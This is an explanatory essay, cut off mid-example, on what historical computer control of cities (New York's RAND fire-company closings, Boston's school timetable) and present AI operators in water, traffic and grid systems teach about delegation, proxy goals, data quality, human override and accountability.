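# What computerized city and economy management teaches about overseeing AI that runs city infrastructure

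## Computer control of cities and economies: the basic ideas

Governments began using computers to help run cities and national economies in the 1960s. Early programs compared sites for fire companies and worked out how much steel Soviet factories would need. Later systems drove metro trains, dispatched ambulances and sent debt notices to people on benefits. In the past few years, water utilities, traffic departments and grid companies have added software that learns from data, and some of it controls equipment with little human involvement.

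An *AI operator* is an AI system that runs part of a city service by reading its data and choosing or carrying out actions. *Staff* are the people who do such work. Few AI operators have a long public record, but older computer systems for managing cities and economies do, because several failed badly enough to lead to inquiries, lawsuits or decades of argument among historians. These failures were of four kinds: the goal was wrong, the data were bad, nobody could take over in time, or nobody was accountable for the result. The example of a water pump can illustrate all four.

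### The control loop

A town might store its water in a 6-meter-deep tank on a hill, filled by a pump. A sensor measures the water level and sends it to a small controller, which starts the pump when the level falls to 3 meters and stops it at 5. This repeated cycle of measuring a system, comparing the measurement with a goal, and acting is a *control loop*.

The gap between the two levels keeps the pump from wearing out quickly. With a single level of 4 meters, the pump would start just below that level and stop just above it, many times an hour.

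A loop can go wrong even when every part works. Suppose the tank has a surface area of 200 square meters, the pump delivers 300 cubic meters an hour and the town draws 100. While the pump runs, the depth rises by (300 − 100) / 200 = 1 meter an hour, so the climb from 3 meters to 5 takes two hours. If the readings arrive half an hour late, the pump stops at 5.5 meters instead of 5. If they arrive an hour late, the water reaches the brim at 6 meters, and with any longer delay it spills.

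A planned economy is also a control loop, in which factory reports act as the sensor and ministry orders act as the pump. The reports can be weeks old and, unlike a float in a tank, they come from people who may have reasons to slant them.

### Degrees of delegation

The *degree of delegation* is how far people have handed a decision over to a computer. There are four degrees, from lowest to highest. A computer that *informs* shows the depth of the tank on a screen, and someone on the staff decides when to start the pump. A computer that *recommends* displays "start the pump now", but the pump doesn't start until a person presses the button. A computer that *acts unless stopped* displays a notice that the pump will start in ten minutes, and staff can cancel before then. A computer that *acts alone* starts the pump itself, as the controller on the hill does.

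The most important distinction on this scale is between the lower two degrees, which count as advising, and the upper two, which count as acting. A computer that acts unless stopped will go ahead even if no one is in the control room, whereas one that only informs or recommends changes nothing until a person acts.

Engineers who plan AI for water networks use similar steps. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026) proposes a system for Jordan that starts with alerts to staff, moves on to recommendations that need approval, and ends with autonomous control under human oversight. In practice, though, the computer can have more control than the design gives it if staff approve every recommendation without reading it.

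The historical cases spread across the whole scale.

| Date | Place | Task | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1978 | New York | Comparing plans to close or move fire companies | Recommended |
| 1960s–1980s | Soviet Union | Calculations for the economic plan | Informed |
| From 1969 | United States | Simulating the growth and decline of whole cities | Informed |
| 1971–1973 | Chile | Project Cybersyn: flagging unusual figures from state-run factories | Informed |
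| From 1972 | San Francisco Bay Area and Washington | Driving metro trains | Acted unless stopped |
| 1992 | London | Choosing and dispatching ambulances | Acted unless stopped |
| 2003 | Ohio | Warning control-room staff of faults on the power grid | Informed |
| 2013–2015 | Michigan | Finding that people had claimed unemployment benefit by fraud | Acted alone |
| 2015–2019 | Australia | Calculating and raising welfare debts | Acted alone |
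| 2017 | Boston | Proposing start times for public schools | Recommended |
| 2020s | San Francisco | Driving cars with nobody at the wheel | Acted alone |

Some of these classifications are judgment calls. Australia's debt system looks like one that acts unless stopped, because it allowed objections, but it relied on the welfare recipient with the debt to object.

Several of the most famous systems only advised people. In New York, city officials closed fire companies after seeing the results of the city's fire models. Cybersyn's software sent warnings to managers and ministers but could not start or stop factory machines. Both cases are therefore poor evidence about machines escaping human control, but much better evidence about how officials use computer results. Problems with how officials use those results remain even when a person makes the final decision.

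### Four ways for a pump to fail

The *specification* is the written or coded statement of what a system should achieve and what it must not do. For the pump, it is two numbers. Suppose the council wants a smaller electricity bill and lowers the starting level from 3 meters to 1, so that the pump can wait for cheap night-time power. The loop keeps to the new levels, but a warehouse catches fire on an evening when the tank stands at 1.2 meters, and the fire brigade runs out of water. The equipment worked, but the specified goal was wrong. This mistake was easy to make because depth is a *proxy measure*, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for the real goal, which was to have enough water for the town's taps and hydrants.

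*Data quality* is whether the data are true, complete, timely and relevant enough for the decision they are used to make. If the starting level is set back to 3 meters but the sensor sticks at 4, the controller receives a reading between its two limits and leaves the pump as it was. Even though nothing is wrong with the specification, a pump that was running will run until the tank overflows, and one that was off will stay off until the town runs out of water.

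*Human override* is the practical ability of staff to notice a bad action, stop it and run the service another way. If the tank has a separate alarm that rings at 5 meters, but the only stop button is in a pump house ninety minutes away by road, the town has an override only in name. The water takes sixty minutes to rise from 5 meters to the brim, so the tank overflows before anyone can reach the button. Staff also need a *fallback*, a simpler automatic or manual way of running the service when the main system is off. For the tank, this could be a mechanical float valve or a worker with a dipstick and a telephone.

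Now the water runs into the houses below. The residents complain to the water company, which sends them to the contractor who installed the controller, who sends them to the maker of the sensor. The council says it gave up running the service years ago. The residents lack *political accountability*, the duty of identifiable officials to explain a decision, correct it and face consequences before courts, councils and voters. Although its absence did not cause this flood, it makes another more likely, because nobody with the power to move the stop button has much reason to.

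Real failures usually combine these, and it helps to ask which repair would have made a difference. Adding a sensor would not have saved the warehouse, and moving the stop button closer would still have left the residents with no one to vote out.

### Operational technology and its layers

The sensor, the pump and the controller are *operational technology*, the hardware and software that run physical processes such as pumping, signalling and switching. Engineers commonly sort this technology and the office networks above it into the numbered levels of the Purdue model. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, use the model in joint guidance on AI. Level 0 holds field devices, such as the tank's sensor and the pump. Level 1 holds local controllers. Level 2 holds the screens and supervisory software that staff use to watch a single process, and level 3 holds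 the systems that cover a whole site. Levels 4 and 5 are business networks.

The agencies place predictive machine learning mostly at levels 0 to 3, and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, mostly at levels 4 and 5. A system's level limits how much operators can delegate to it. For example, software on a business network can only give advice about the pump until someone connects it to the controller.

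### What AI operators do in cities in late 2026

The best-described AI for traffic signals, Google's Project Green Light, is an advisory tool. It infers from phone movements how the signals at an intersection currently run and proposes small changes, such as moving five seconds from one phase to another. Boston has used it since 2024. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, formerly the city's Chief of Streets, explains in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light* that the software has no link to the signal controls. Engineers read each proposal on a dashboard and decide whether to make the change.

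By his account, Boston has adopted proposals at more than a quarter of its 900 signalized intersections, and delay at the modified ones fell by 13 percent on average. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*, an earlier release covering 114 intersections, reports a similar figure, 13.5 percent, from an evaluation with INRIX, a traffic-data company. But engineers reversed the changes at about a third of locations because they had not helped or had made things worse. An engineer had reviewed and passed each of those changes beforehand, and the problems were found only by measuring the results on the street.

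The rest of Franklin-Hodge's account resembles the pump example, but with traffic signals. Some of the opportunities the software found came from broken vehicle detectors and wrongly configured signal plans. It sometimes got the existing phases wrong at complicated intersections. A longer signal cycle near a train station might speed up cars but make pedestrians, the street's main users, wait longer. He considers such trade-offs policy choices that transportation leaders must not hand to software, however good it becomes.

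Vancouver began a pilot of the same system on July 17, 2026, to run until the end of 2027. The AI advises there too, and the city told Daily Hive that Google will have no connection to its signals and will not receive its existing timing plans (*City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*, 2026).

AI does act on traffic signals in a narrower job, clearing the way for emergency vehicles. *Urban Artificial Intelligence in Mobility Infrastructure* (Mehan, 2025) describes systems in Fremont, California, and in Seattle that predict when a fire engine or ambulance will reach an intersection and turn the lights green ahead of it. In Fremont, fixed rules first let pedestrians, cyclists and cross traffic clear the intersection. In Seattle, rule-based signal logic serves as a fallback, keeping the safety protocols in force if the AI goes offline. Mehan's figures for time saved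 are weak evidence because they come largely from trade press and company announcements.

Water treatment has gone further. AI acts on the whole treatment process at the Hwaseong plant of K-water, South Korea's state water company. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (2025), a presentation by Dong gi Shin of K-water, describes models trained on one to three years of the plant's data. They recalculate every one to five minutes, then set valves, chemical doses and equipment schedules across eight processes. To dose coagulant, the chemical that makes dirt clump together and sink, the software sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, predicts the dose, injects it and adjusts it as new readings come in. Staff used to set the dose from laboratory tests and experience, and needed more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change in the water.

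Outsiders describe the plant similarly. The American Water Works Association, whose leaders visited, lists inlet valves, dosing, filtration and energy use among the things AI runs there (AWWA, 2025). Notes by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government record minimal human involvement in setting the doses, and 25 employees working in shifts. People are still on site, but their presence doesn't show how well they could take over. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background*, a page from an infrastructure certification scheme, praises the system for eliminating reliance on manual intervention during crises. This is an odd thing to praise, because a crisis is when the incoming water is least likely to resemble the training data and the plant most needs staff who can step in.

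K-water counts 43 plants in its national program. Daejeon, a city with its own waterworks, also lets AI act, and its AI-based system for injecting coagulant automatically has begun full operation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. Busan so far only plans to use autonomous operation, at one of its plants, according to Busan Metropolitan City's *Mayor Park Heong-joon* (2026). The United States was much further behind in a survey from before 2025, *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*. Twelve utilities, or 24 percent of those asked, had used AI in some form, and none had fully integrated it into continuing operations.

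Grid control rooms are split on whether to let AI act on its own, and Switzerland's national grid company does. Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment, and the company closes any gap by buying reserve power called *control energy*. Swissgrid (2026) reports that its software for choosing this energy at first only made recommendations. Busy staff hardly used it, partly because it took too much time, and the company brought in interns to increase its use. Between January and May 2025, the company turned the tool into an autopilot that selects and activates control energy by itself, while staff regularly check the results. The company solved the staff's lack of time by removing the step at which they approved the tool's advice, and caution about that advice did not prevent the change.

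At TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, an AI tool called GridOptions advises staff. It looks up to 24 hours ahead for overloaded lines and offers a range of remedies, with the evidence for and against each. People make and carry out every decision. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with all eight of the senior staff who use the tool. All eight completed the set tasks, some with help, and the three who rated their workload found it minimal. The trial included no case in which the tool offered a poor solution, so it did not test whether staff would notice one.

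The large American grid companies also limit AI to advising staff. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes software that gives control-room staff in Texas insights and recommendations. In 2025, California's grid company announced a pilot in which an AI assistant compares planned outages with past ones and flags mismatches for staff, Government Technology reported. PJM, whose grid covers much of the eastern United States, uses AI to help review applications from new power plants. Speaking of the control room, its chief strategy officer, Aftab Khan (2026), said in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid".

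The AI that runs Hwaseong is conventional machine learning that performs a narrow numerical task. Agents built on language models, which can plan and call other software, appear in this field mainly in prototypes. *WaterAdmin* (2026) pairs such agents with an optimizer that sets pumps and valves and was trained in a simulated water network. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) uses agents to run grid simulations and summarize the results for engineers, but not to operate live switches. The water industry has not yet decided where to use such agents. A guidebook due in January 2027, announced in Water Online's *SWAN Agentic AI Guidebook*, will cover where utilities should avoid them.

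### A biased record

Failures of computer control are better documented than successes. A flood or a wave of wrongful debts can lead to an inquiry with the power to demand documents, but nobody investigates a pump that has kept a tank between two levels for thirty years. The historical cases are therefore a biased sample. They show how computer control fails but not how often, and counting them would wrongly suggest that nearly all such systems end badly.

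The evidence on present AI operators leans the other way, in the systems' favor, because the organizations that run them wrote much of it. Swissgrid wrote the account of its autopilot, and the savings reported at Hwaseong are K-water's own figures. The published figures for Hwaseong are also hard to reconcile. Shin credits the development stage with a 4 percent cut in chemicals, while the Blue Dot Network page gives 14 percent for the same plant and also reports a 117 percent carbon reduction. Boston's reversed signal changes are better evidence than most of these claims because they give a rough failure rate for a system in ordinary use, and the former official who published it considers the system a success.

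## Using response time to decide which fire stations to close: New York, 1968–1978

In January 1968, New York City began a partnership with the RAND Corporation, a research organization that grew out of analysis for the U.S. Air Force in the Second World War. The New York City-RAND Institute worked on fire, policing, housing and hospitals until it closed in September 1975. Its fire project produced formulas and computer models that officials consulted when they shut fire companies from 1972 onward. In the same years, fire and abandonment emptied large parts of the South Bronx and central Brooklyn.

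People still dispute how far the closings were to blame, but it is clearer why the models identified those companies for closing. The project judged fire protection by response time, the time a crew takes to reach an alarm, and tried to even it out between similar areas. This rule removes companies from the areas where they are closest together, which in New York were often the areas with the most fires.

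### Alarms, punch cards and stopwatches

A fire company is a crew with its vehicle, usually a ladder truck or an engine that pumps water. Green and Kolesar (2004), in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, report that alarms rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968 while the department's resources stayed almost constant. Some companies went out more than 8,000 times a year, nearly once an hour. Kolesar worked on the fire project, so this is an insider's account, though a fairly frank one.

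Adding fire companies had relieved busy ones less than the department expected. In July 1967 it added Engine 85 to Engine 82's firehouse in the South Bronx, expecting to halve Engine 82's work. In 1968 Engine 82 was still the busiest company in the city, and Engine 85 was the second busiest. RAND's explanation, quoted in Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe's rebuttal *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*, was that dispatchers sent three engines to an alarm if three were free, and fewer if not. At busy times the new engine mostly went to trash fires and false alarms as an extra second or third engine that wasn't needed, so it took little work off Engine 82.

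Wolfe is a relative of John O'Hagan, the fire chief of those years, and wrote to defend him against Flood's book. Her judgments are partisan, but she takes many of her figures from the department's annual reports and court papers.

The RAND team's first job was the alarm network, a telegraph system designed for horse-drawn engines. The team soon persuaded the department that the work should also cover where fire companies were stationed and how many went to each alarm. Nobody had analyzed the five years of alarm records on punch cards, and the cards were in such poor shape that cleaning them up took months. Team members also went to fires, slept in firehouses and sat beside the dispatchers.

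They then built a simulation of firefighting. The program generated alarms, sent simulated companies to them under chosen rules, and recorded how far each company travelled and how many were free. Testing those rules in the real city would have been expensive or dangerous.

No one in the department knew how fast its engines went, so the team timed them with stopwatches. The firefighters' union resisted, and some of the stopwatches hit firehouse walls. *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances* (Kolesar and colleagues, 1975) describes a trip as acceleration, cruising and braking. With acceleration *a* and cruising speed *v*, a trip of distance *D* takes 2√(*D*/*a*) if it is too short for the engine to reach cruising speed. A longer trip takes *v*/*a* + *D*/*v*. Traffic and the hour of the day seemed to make little difference.

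The sample was narrow. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, epidemiologists who became the project's best-known critics, count 2,000 timed trips by 15 units, of which eleven were in Lower Manhattan and none was an engine (Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, an excerpt from their 1998 book). Wolfe answers that engines lacked precise enough odometers, and that the team chose moderately busy companies because the busiest had no time to fill in reports. Those reasons are understandable, but the choice of companies left the team with the least data on speeds in the districts under the most strain.

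### The square root law

Kolesar, tired of case-by-case calculations, wondered aloud whether a simple law could give the number of companies a district needed. Edward Blum, the project's leader, replied that response distance falls with the square root of the number of companies, because "Distance is the square root of area." Kolesar and Blum developed the idea in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances* (1973).

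Take a district of area *A* with *N* free companies spread evenly across it. Each covers a patch of area *A*/*N*. If the patch is a square, its sides are √(*A*/*N*) long. Put the firehouse in the middle and let the streets run parallel to the sides. An alarm somewhere in the patch is on average a quarter of a side away east or west, and another quarter north or south, so the average trip is half a side:

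*D* = ½ √(*A*/*N*)

For other shapes and street plans, the ½ becomes a different constant, *k*, but the square root stays. Halving the average distance therefore takes four times as many companies, and removing one company from a well-supplied district seems to do very little harm.

Suppose 16 fire companies cover 16 square miles and all are idle. The average trip is half a mile. If one company closes and the other 15 spread out evenly, the average becomes ½√(16/15), or 0.516 mile, an increase of about 3 percent. At 20 miles an hour, the speed that the Wallaces say RAND assumed in its early work, this adds three seconds. But the average doesn't reflect the much larger change for a household beside the closed firehouse. If the other companies stay where they are, the nearest one is now a mile away, or three minutes at the same speed.

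Now suppose that 8 of the 16 companies are always out at fires, leaving 8 free. The average trip is ½√(16/8), or 0.707 mile. Closing a company doesn't reduce the number of alarms, so 8 of the remaining 15 are still busy and 7 are free. The average trip becomes ½√(16/7), or 0.756 mile. The same cut now lengthens the trip by about 7 percent, and the extra distance is three times what it was in the idle district.

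### Models with and without busy companies

The team knew this. *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times* (Kolesar, 1975) estimates the number of busy engines by multiplying the alarm rate by the engine-hours each alarm uses. For example, four alarms an hour, each using two engine-hours, keep eight engines busy. The formula subtracts the busy engines from the number stationed in the area before it calculates travel time.

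Even this is slightly too optimistic. If 12 companies are free half the time and 4 are free the other half, the average is 8, for which the law gives a distance of 0.71 mile. But the distances for 12 and 4 companies are 0.58 and 1.00 mile, which average 0.79. Ignall, Kolesar and Walker (1978) describe this problem in *Using Simulation to Develop and Validate Analytic Models* and test how much it matters, using seven simulated runs of the Bronx with about 3,500 alarms each. They found the law close enough to use. For ladder companies in the South Bronx, however, the best-fitting power was −0.62 instead of −0.5. On that curve, going from eight free companies to seven adds about 9 percent to the trip, so the law tends to understate the harm where companies are scarce.

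Alarms in busy districts were also less likely to get a second ladder company, a disadvantage that the distance to the nearest company doesn't measure. Under the dispatch rule, an alarm should get two ladder companies if two are free nearby. Ignall and colleagues found that the chance of getting both was roughly the square of the fraction of time that each was available. In one simulated run, ladder companies in the North Bronx were free about half the time, and only a quarter of the alarms that should have gotten two did. The team also had a model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, that predicted how often any given number of companies would be busy at once.

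The *firehouse siting model*, which was later used to choose particular firehouses, used a map of alarm boxes and firehouses to calculate travel times from each house to the boxes around it. These times were static, meaning they were calculated as if every company were at home and free. Such a model gives the same answer for the idle district and the busy one, 3 percent in both, and so understates the damage in the busy one by more than half.

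The shortcut was reasonable in the smaller cities where RAND first used it. Walker (1974), in *An Approach to Solving Municipal Emergency Service Deployment Problems*, says that Yonkers had two alarms in progress at once less than 2 percent of the time, while Brooklyn could have 20 or 25 at once on a summer evening. Low call rates let the team replace the simulation with simpler, more static models. RAND's *Firehouse Site Evaluation Model* (1974), a guide for officials, explained when to use each of its location models. New York began using the siting model for its own closings in 1975.

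How much this distorted the closings depends on the year. By the Wallaces' account, the cuts of 1972 and 1974 relied on a formula that subtracts busy companies from the number available, using rough averages. From 1975 the department used that formula to choose the areas and the siting model to choose companies within them. Assuming that every company was in its station could therefore have led the department to close the wrong company in a busy area, but it didn't cause the department to choose busy areas for cuts.

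### Who decided, and how many companies closed

In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others. It also began sending fewer companies to alarms that were likely to be minor. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (1975), the team's own account, reports savings of over $5 million a year. The project cost about $500,000 a year, less than a single company did.

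The team had also found waste in the shift schedule, which kept the same number of companies on duty around the clock although alarms peaked sharply in the evening. Changing the shifts would have matched crews to alarms without closing any firehouses, but the union opposed and defeated every version of the change.

By 1974 the city was in a severe budget crisis, and the mayor's office asked for more closings. The department used the models to look for closings that would lengthen response times the least. Officials then changed the lists of proposed closings. Wolfe, citing newspaper reports, says that Mayor Abraham Beame announced twelve closings in 1974 and that O'Hagan persuaded him to reduce the number to eight by offering savings on fireboats and support units. On July 2, 1975, the city laid off 1,600 firefighters and closed 21 companies. Fourteen reopened two days later, when state money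 arrived, and the other seven reopened within about two weeks.

Sources disagree about whether political influence determined which companies survived. The Wallaces say the companies that reopened were mainly in integrated neighborhoods with prospects of gentrification, whose residents could recruit experts and fight the closings. Wolfe replies that the July closings ranged from the Upper East Side to poor parts of Brooklyn, and that all 21 reopened. Green and Kolesar, who have no reason to play down the models' importance, write that some of the other considerations were "overtly political".

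An aide to O'Hagan told Flood that when the chief disliked a result, he made analysts "run it again and check". Wolfe defends this by saying that people normally use simulations by running them repeatedly, and she is right. But someone searching for a convenient answer would also do this, and reviewers could distinguish the two only with a record of every run and its inputs.

The models also helped the city in court. In *Maye v. Lindsay* (1972), firefighters challenged that year's changes, arguing that the way New York provided fire protection violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The city told the U.S. District Court that it had selected the companies carefully and needed the program to "equalize and improve fire protection". A second suit, *Towns v. Beame* (1974), challenged that year's closings as racially motivated. The same court wrote that because the plaintiffs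 had used only statistics and shown no intent to discriminate, the city could answer them by showing that racially neutral criteria had produced the result.

A formula made of areas, alarms and travel times is well suited to passing that test because it doesn't include race. It can still put most of the cuts in Black and Puerto Rican neighborhoods if those have the most companies. Green and Kolesar say the analysis helped defeat the lawsuits. According to Wolfe, both judges refused to stop the closings while the cases went on, and the plaintiffs eventually dropped the suits. So neither case ended in a full ruling on whether the closings were lawful or safe.

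Accounts differ even on the number of closings. Thomson (2012), in *Fire Department Performance Management*, takes a count of 35 from the Wallaces' work, well above the figures in other accounts.

| Account | Period | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* | November 1972 | Companies disbanded; companies moved | 6; 7 |
| Green and Kolesar | To 1978 | Locations closed; companies disbanded for good | 24; 10 |
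| Thomson | 1972–1975 | Companies cut | 35 |
| Wolfe | 1965–1977 | Engine and ladder companies disbanded; opened | 28; 23 |

These figures count different events. When a company moves, its old neighborhood loses protection, but the city hasn't disbanded a company. In 1972 the department disbanded a second ladder company in the Bronx and formed a new one at the same address, which counts as a disbanding even though local protection didn't change. The totals also depend on the years covered. Wolfe's period starts in 1965, so the companies that the city added in the late 1960s offset those it cut in the 1970s and leave a net loss of only five, although the earlier additions did little for people in other neighborhoods whose companies later closed.

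### Response time as a proxy measure

A fire department exists to prevent deaths, injuries and damage. Response time is a proxy for these outcomes, as the team acknowledged. In a passage that Thomson quotes, it presumed that shorter response times would save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown".

Using a proxy made sense because fire deaths were too few to show the effect of moving one company. In 1970, the worst year, 310 civilians died in fires, fewer than one for each company in the city. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) already discussed how to handle loss of life, which is important but rare.

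Property damage is much more common, and Edward Ignall, a member of the team, wanted to use it. The Wallaces describe a memo from 1972 or 1973 in which he asked what a minute of response time was worth and proposed comparing damage with distance in the department's records. He also listed the obstacles: people discover some fires late, some fires grow faster than others, and the records did not show how large a fire was when the crew arrived. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) made such a comparison for 115,000 building fires from 1968 to 1970. It estimated that 3 to 7 percent were already serious when the companies set out. This was the right study to do, but it came out five years after the first closings.

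The choice of response time as a measure did less harm than the decision about how to distribute it across the city. Walker illustrates this with an imaginary city that has ten companies and two halves of about equal size, one with many fires and one with few. The city would put eight companies in the busy half and two in the quiet one to minimize total response time to all fires, but five in each to equalize response time between the halves. Under the square root law, eight and two is the best split if the busy half has eight times as many alarms. Switching to five and five then makes the average trip to an alarm 14 percent longer, even without accounting for companies that are already out on other calls.

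Walker thought neither extreme was right and said the answer depends on local values. People in the quiet half pay taxes too, and fire companies' trips to reach them would be 58 percent longer with two companies than with five. The dispute is about whose goal counts, like the later one over Boston's school hours, and either side can use response time to support its case.

New York leaned toward equalizing response times among similar areas. According to the Wallaces, RAND sorted the city into seven hazard classes, and an area with a shorter response time than others in its class could lose a company. The classes mostly described buildings, such as high-rise offices or one- and two-story frame houses. They were so broad that East Flatbush in Brooklyn, Astoria in Queens and Riverdale in the Bronx shared a class, although their housing and hazards were quite different. Two areas with similar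 buildings could also have very different numbers of fires, but under this comparison the extra companies in one of them would count as surplus.

But Thomson explains that the city had often put those companies there because fires were frequent. The new companies shortened response times, and in the next budget crisis the short times made the same areas candidates for cuts. By her count, 27 of the 35 cuts in the 1970s fell in the areas of highest need. Such cuts would happen even if every reported time were accurate, so the problem differs from the target gaming that plagued Soviet planning. The department specified the wrong goal, asking for evenly spread response times when it needed fewer deaths and less damage.

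In *Rand-HUD Fire Models* (1980), a letter to the journal *Management Science*, the Wallaces attacked the use of travel time and charged that RAND had tested its formulas only against its own simulation. (HUD, the federal housing department, was paying to spread the models to other cities.) They also said that fire service had got worse by almost every real measure, and that this had set off an epidemic of fires.

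The charge about testing is partly right. Ignall and colleagues say that checking the square root law against real cuts was "unthinkable" because it might have endangered lives, so they used the simulation instead. They don't discuss whether the simulation matched reality, except to say in a footnote that it had passed tests of "face" validity, meaning that it looked right. But Kolesar and Blum did use some empirical measurements, and the travel speeds came from real streets. The models had better evidence for how far engines travelled than for how the extra distance affected the loss of lives or homes.

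The reply, *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* (1980), by Jan Chaiken and colleagues, complained that the Wallaces were repeating allegations more than three years old, and that the paper they claimed to be answering was about other cities and barely mentioned New York. That was a fair complaint about the Wallaces' letter, but it did not answer their charges. In their 2004 retrospective, Green and Kolesar treat the critics mainly as part of the political opposition. They explain in detail how the models came to influence decisions but say little about what happened to fires afterward.

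In 2003 the fire department used the siting model to support closing six more firehouses. The original program could weight response times by how often fires occurred in each place, which protects busy areas. The analysts noticed that this ability had been lost over the years, but nobody understood the old code well enough to restore it, so they made rough corrections by hand. Thomson found that most of those closings, and most of the twenty more that the department proposed in 2011, were again in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls.

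### How far the closings caused the fires

In the Wallaces' explanation, fire and abandonment spread like a disease. A slow or small response lets a fire destroy more of a building. The tenants leave, landlords nearby stop maintaining their property or walk away, and the empty buildings burn in turn. This is plausible, but the formulas leave it out because the alarm rate in them doesn't depend on closings. In the busy district above, closing one company lengthened trips by 7 percent. If the closing also let alarms rise from 4 an hour to 4.5, nine companies would be busy, six would be free, and trips would be 15 percent longer than before the closing.

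The closings can't have started the fires. Alarms had nearly doubled by 1968, four years before the first cuts, and the Wallaces date the contagion to that year, when the city was still adding companies. Wolfe's figures from the annual reports show building fires rising by a fifth, from 47,492 in 1969 to 56,810 in 1976. About two-thirds of the increase was in vacant buildings, although the 1976 figure for vacant buildings includes some that were only partly vacant. This is consistent both with landlords abandoning buildings that later burned and with the Wallaces' theory that fires caused the abandonment, so it doesn't establish which explanation is right. Building fires had fallen to 44,670 by 1978, but that doesn't show the closings were harmless, since the Bronx had lost about 300,000 residents over the decade and many of its most vulnerable buildings were gone.

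Estimates of arson vary too widely to help much. The Wallaces say proven arson was never more than a small share of building fires. Wolfe cites a fire chief who thought in 1977 that 25 to 40 percent were deliberate and that marshals would have confirmed this if they had investigated every fire. Even a deliberate fire does more damage if the engine comes late.

The fiscal crisis also shrank the uniformed force from 14,325 in 1970 to around 11,500 in 1975. At the same time, the city took one firefighter off each engine and ladder crew and cut the standard response from three engines to two. Any harm from these changes is hard to separate from the harm done by closing companies.

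The death figures support the critics less than the fire figures do. The Wallaces projected 340 civilian deaths for 1976, but the actual number was 289, below the 1970 peak. Wolfe also reports that deaths per building fire were lower in 1972–1978 than in 1958–1971. That is a weak defense of the closings, because if they caused additional fires and most of those fires killed nobody, deaths per fire would fall while the city became more dangerous.

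The Wallaces also argue that the city wanted to clear poor neighborhoods. They point to Roger Starr, the city's housing administrator, who in 1976 urged "planned shrinkage", the withdrawal of services from declining areas. His proposal is good evidence of what one senior official wanted by 1976, but much weaker evidence of why the fire department chose particular companies to close in 1972. The response-time rule would have selected many of the same neighborhoods even if nobody had intended to clear them.

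The closings probably made some fires worse, because the project's own formulas predict that companies would take longer to reach fires afterward, especially where they were already busy. No one knows how many homes or lives were lost as a result. A study would need to compare areas that lost a company with similar areas that kept theirs, before and after the cuts. That comparison is difficult because New York closed so many companies in places where fires were already out of control.

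## Who sets the goal: Boston's school timetable of 2017

In 2017 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took on two related jobs for Boston Public Schools, planning bus routes and choosing a start time for each of the district's 125 schools. Dimitris Bertsimas, a professor of operations research, wrote the software with two doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin. The district started using the new routes that autumn and saved almost $5 million a year. It published the new start times in December but withdrew them before Christmas.

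New York's fire department had judged its closings by a single proxy, response time. Boston had several conflicting goals for its school start times, so someone had to decide how much weight to give each.

### Fifty fewer buses

Boston spent $120 million in 2016 taking nearly 30,000 students to about 230 public, private and charter schools, as Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, reports in The Regulatory Review. Planning the routes by hand took ten staff members more than 3,000 hours, according to *2019 Edelman Finalist Boston Public Schools*, a page from INFORMS, the professional association for operations research. In the spring of 2017 the district held a contest for a better method, and the MIT entry produced a full set of routes in about half an hour.

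*From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes how the routing program works. The program assigns students to stops within walking distance and links each school's stops into trips. It makes several versions of each school's trips, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides. Then it picks one version per school so that as many buses as possible can finish one school's trip and go on to another's. The cheapest plan for a single school can be a bad one for the city, because a long trip may make the bus too late to serve the next school.

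The program's plan needed 530 buses, compared with 650 in the manual plan. The district removed only 50 buses in the first year, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

### How the software scored a timetable

Start times affect how many buses are needed because a bus that delivers students to a 7:30 school can then serve one that starts at 8:30. By changing the start times as well as the routes, the team found a plan for Boston that needed just 450 buses.

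Each school has a list of candidate times, such as every ten minutes from 7:30 to 9:30. With 13 candidates for each of 125 schools, there are more than 10¹³⁹ possible timetables, far too many to plan bus routes for each. The team therefore used a proxy for transport cost, built from pairs of schools.

For each pair of schools and each pair of candidate times, the program checks how well their bus trips fit together. If a bus can start the second trip as soon as it finishes the first, that pair of trips scores −1, the best value. The score rises to 0 as the gap between trips grows to a set limit. With a limit of 30 minutes, a 15-minute gap scores −0.5. Trips that one bus can't combine also score 0. The program adds these scores to get the routing cost for that pair of schools at those times. Using this measure alone bunched schools in the middle of the morning, so the team added a term that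 rewards spreading them out.

Every other goal becomes a cost too, such as a penalty for each high school that starts early. The program then looks for the timetable with the lowest weighted sum:

total cost = *w*₁ × (cost on goal 1) + *w*₂ × (cost on goal 2) + …

The method changes a few schools at a time, keeps whatever lowers the total, and repeats this from several random starting points. It comes close to the best timetable in tests on invented districts, though it can't prove that no better one exists. The weights *w* come from officials, not from the search.

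### Two schools and two goals

Suppose a high school with 600 students starts at 7:30 and an elementary school with 400 starts at 8:30. The same buses serve both, so the schools must start an hour apart. The district can either keep the present timetable or swap the times. It wants few teenagers to start before 8:00, but it also wants to change the start time of as few students as possible.

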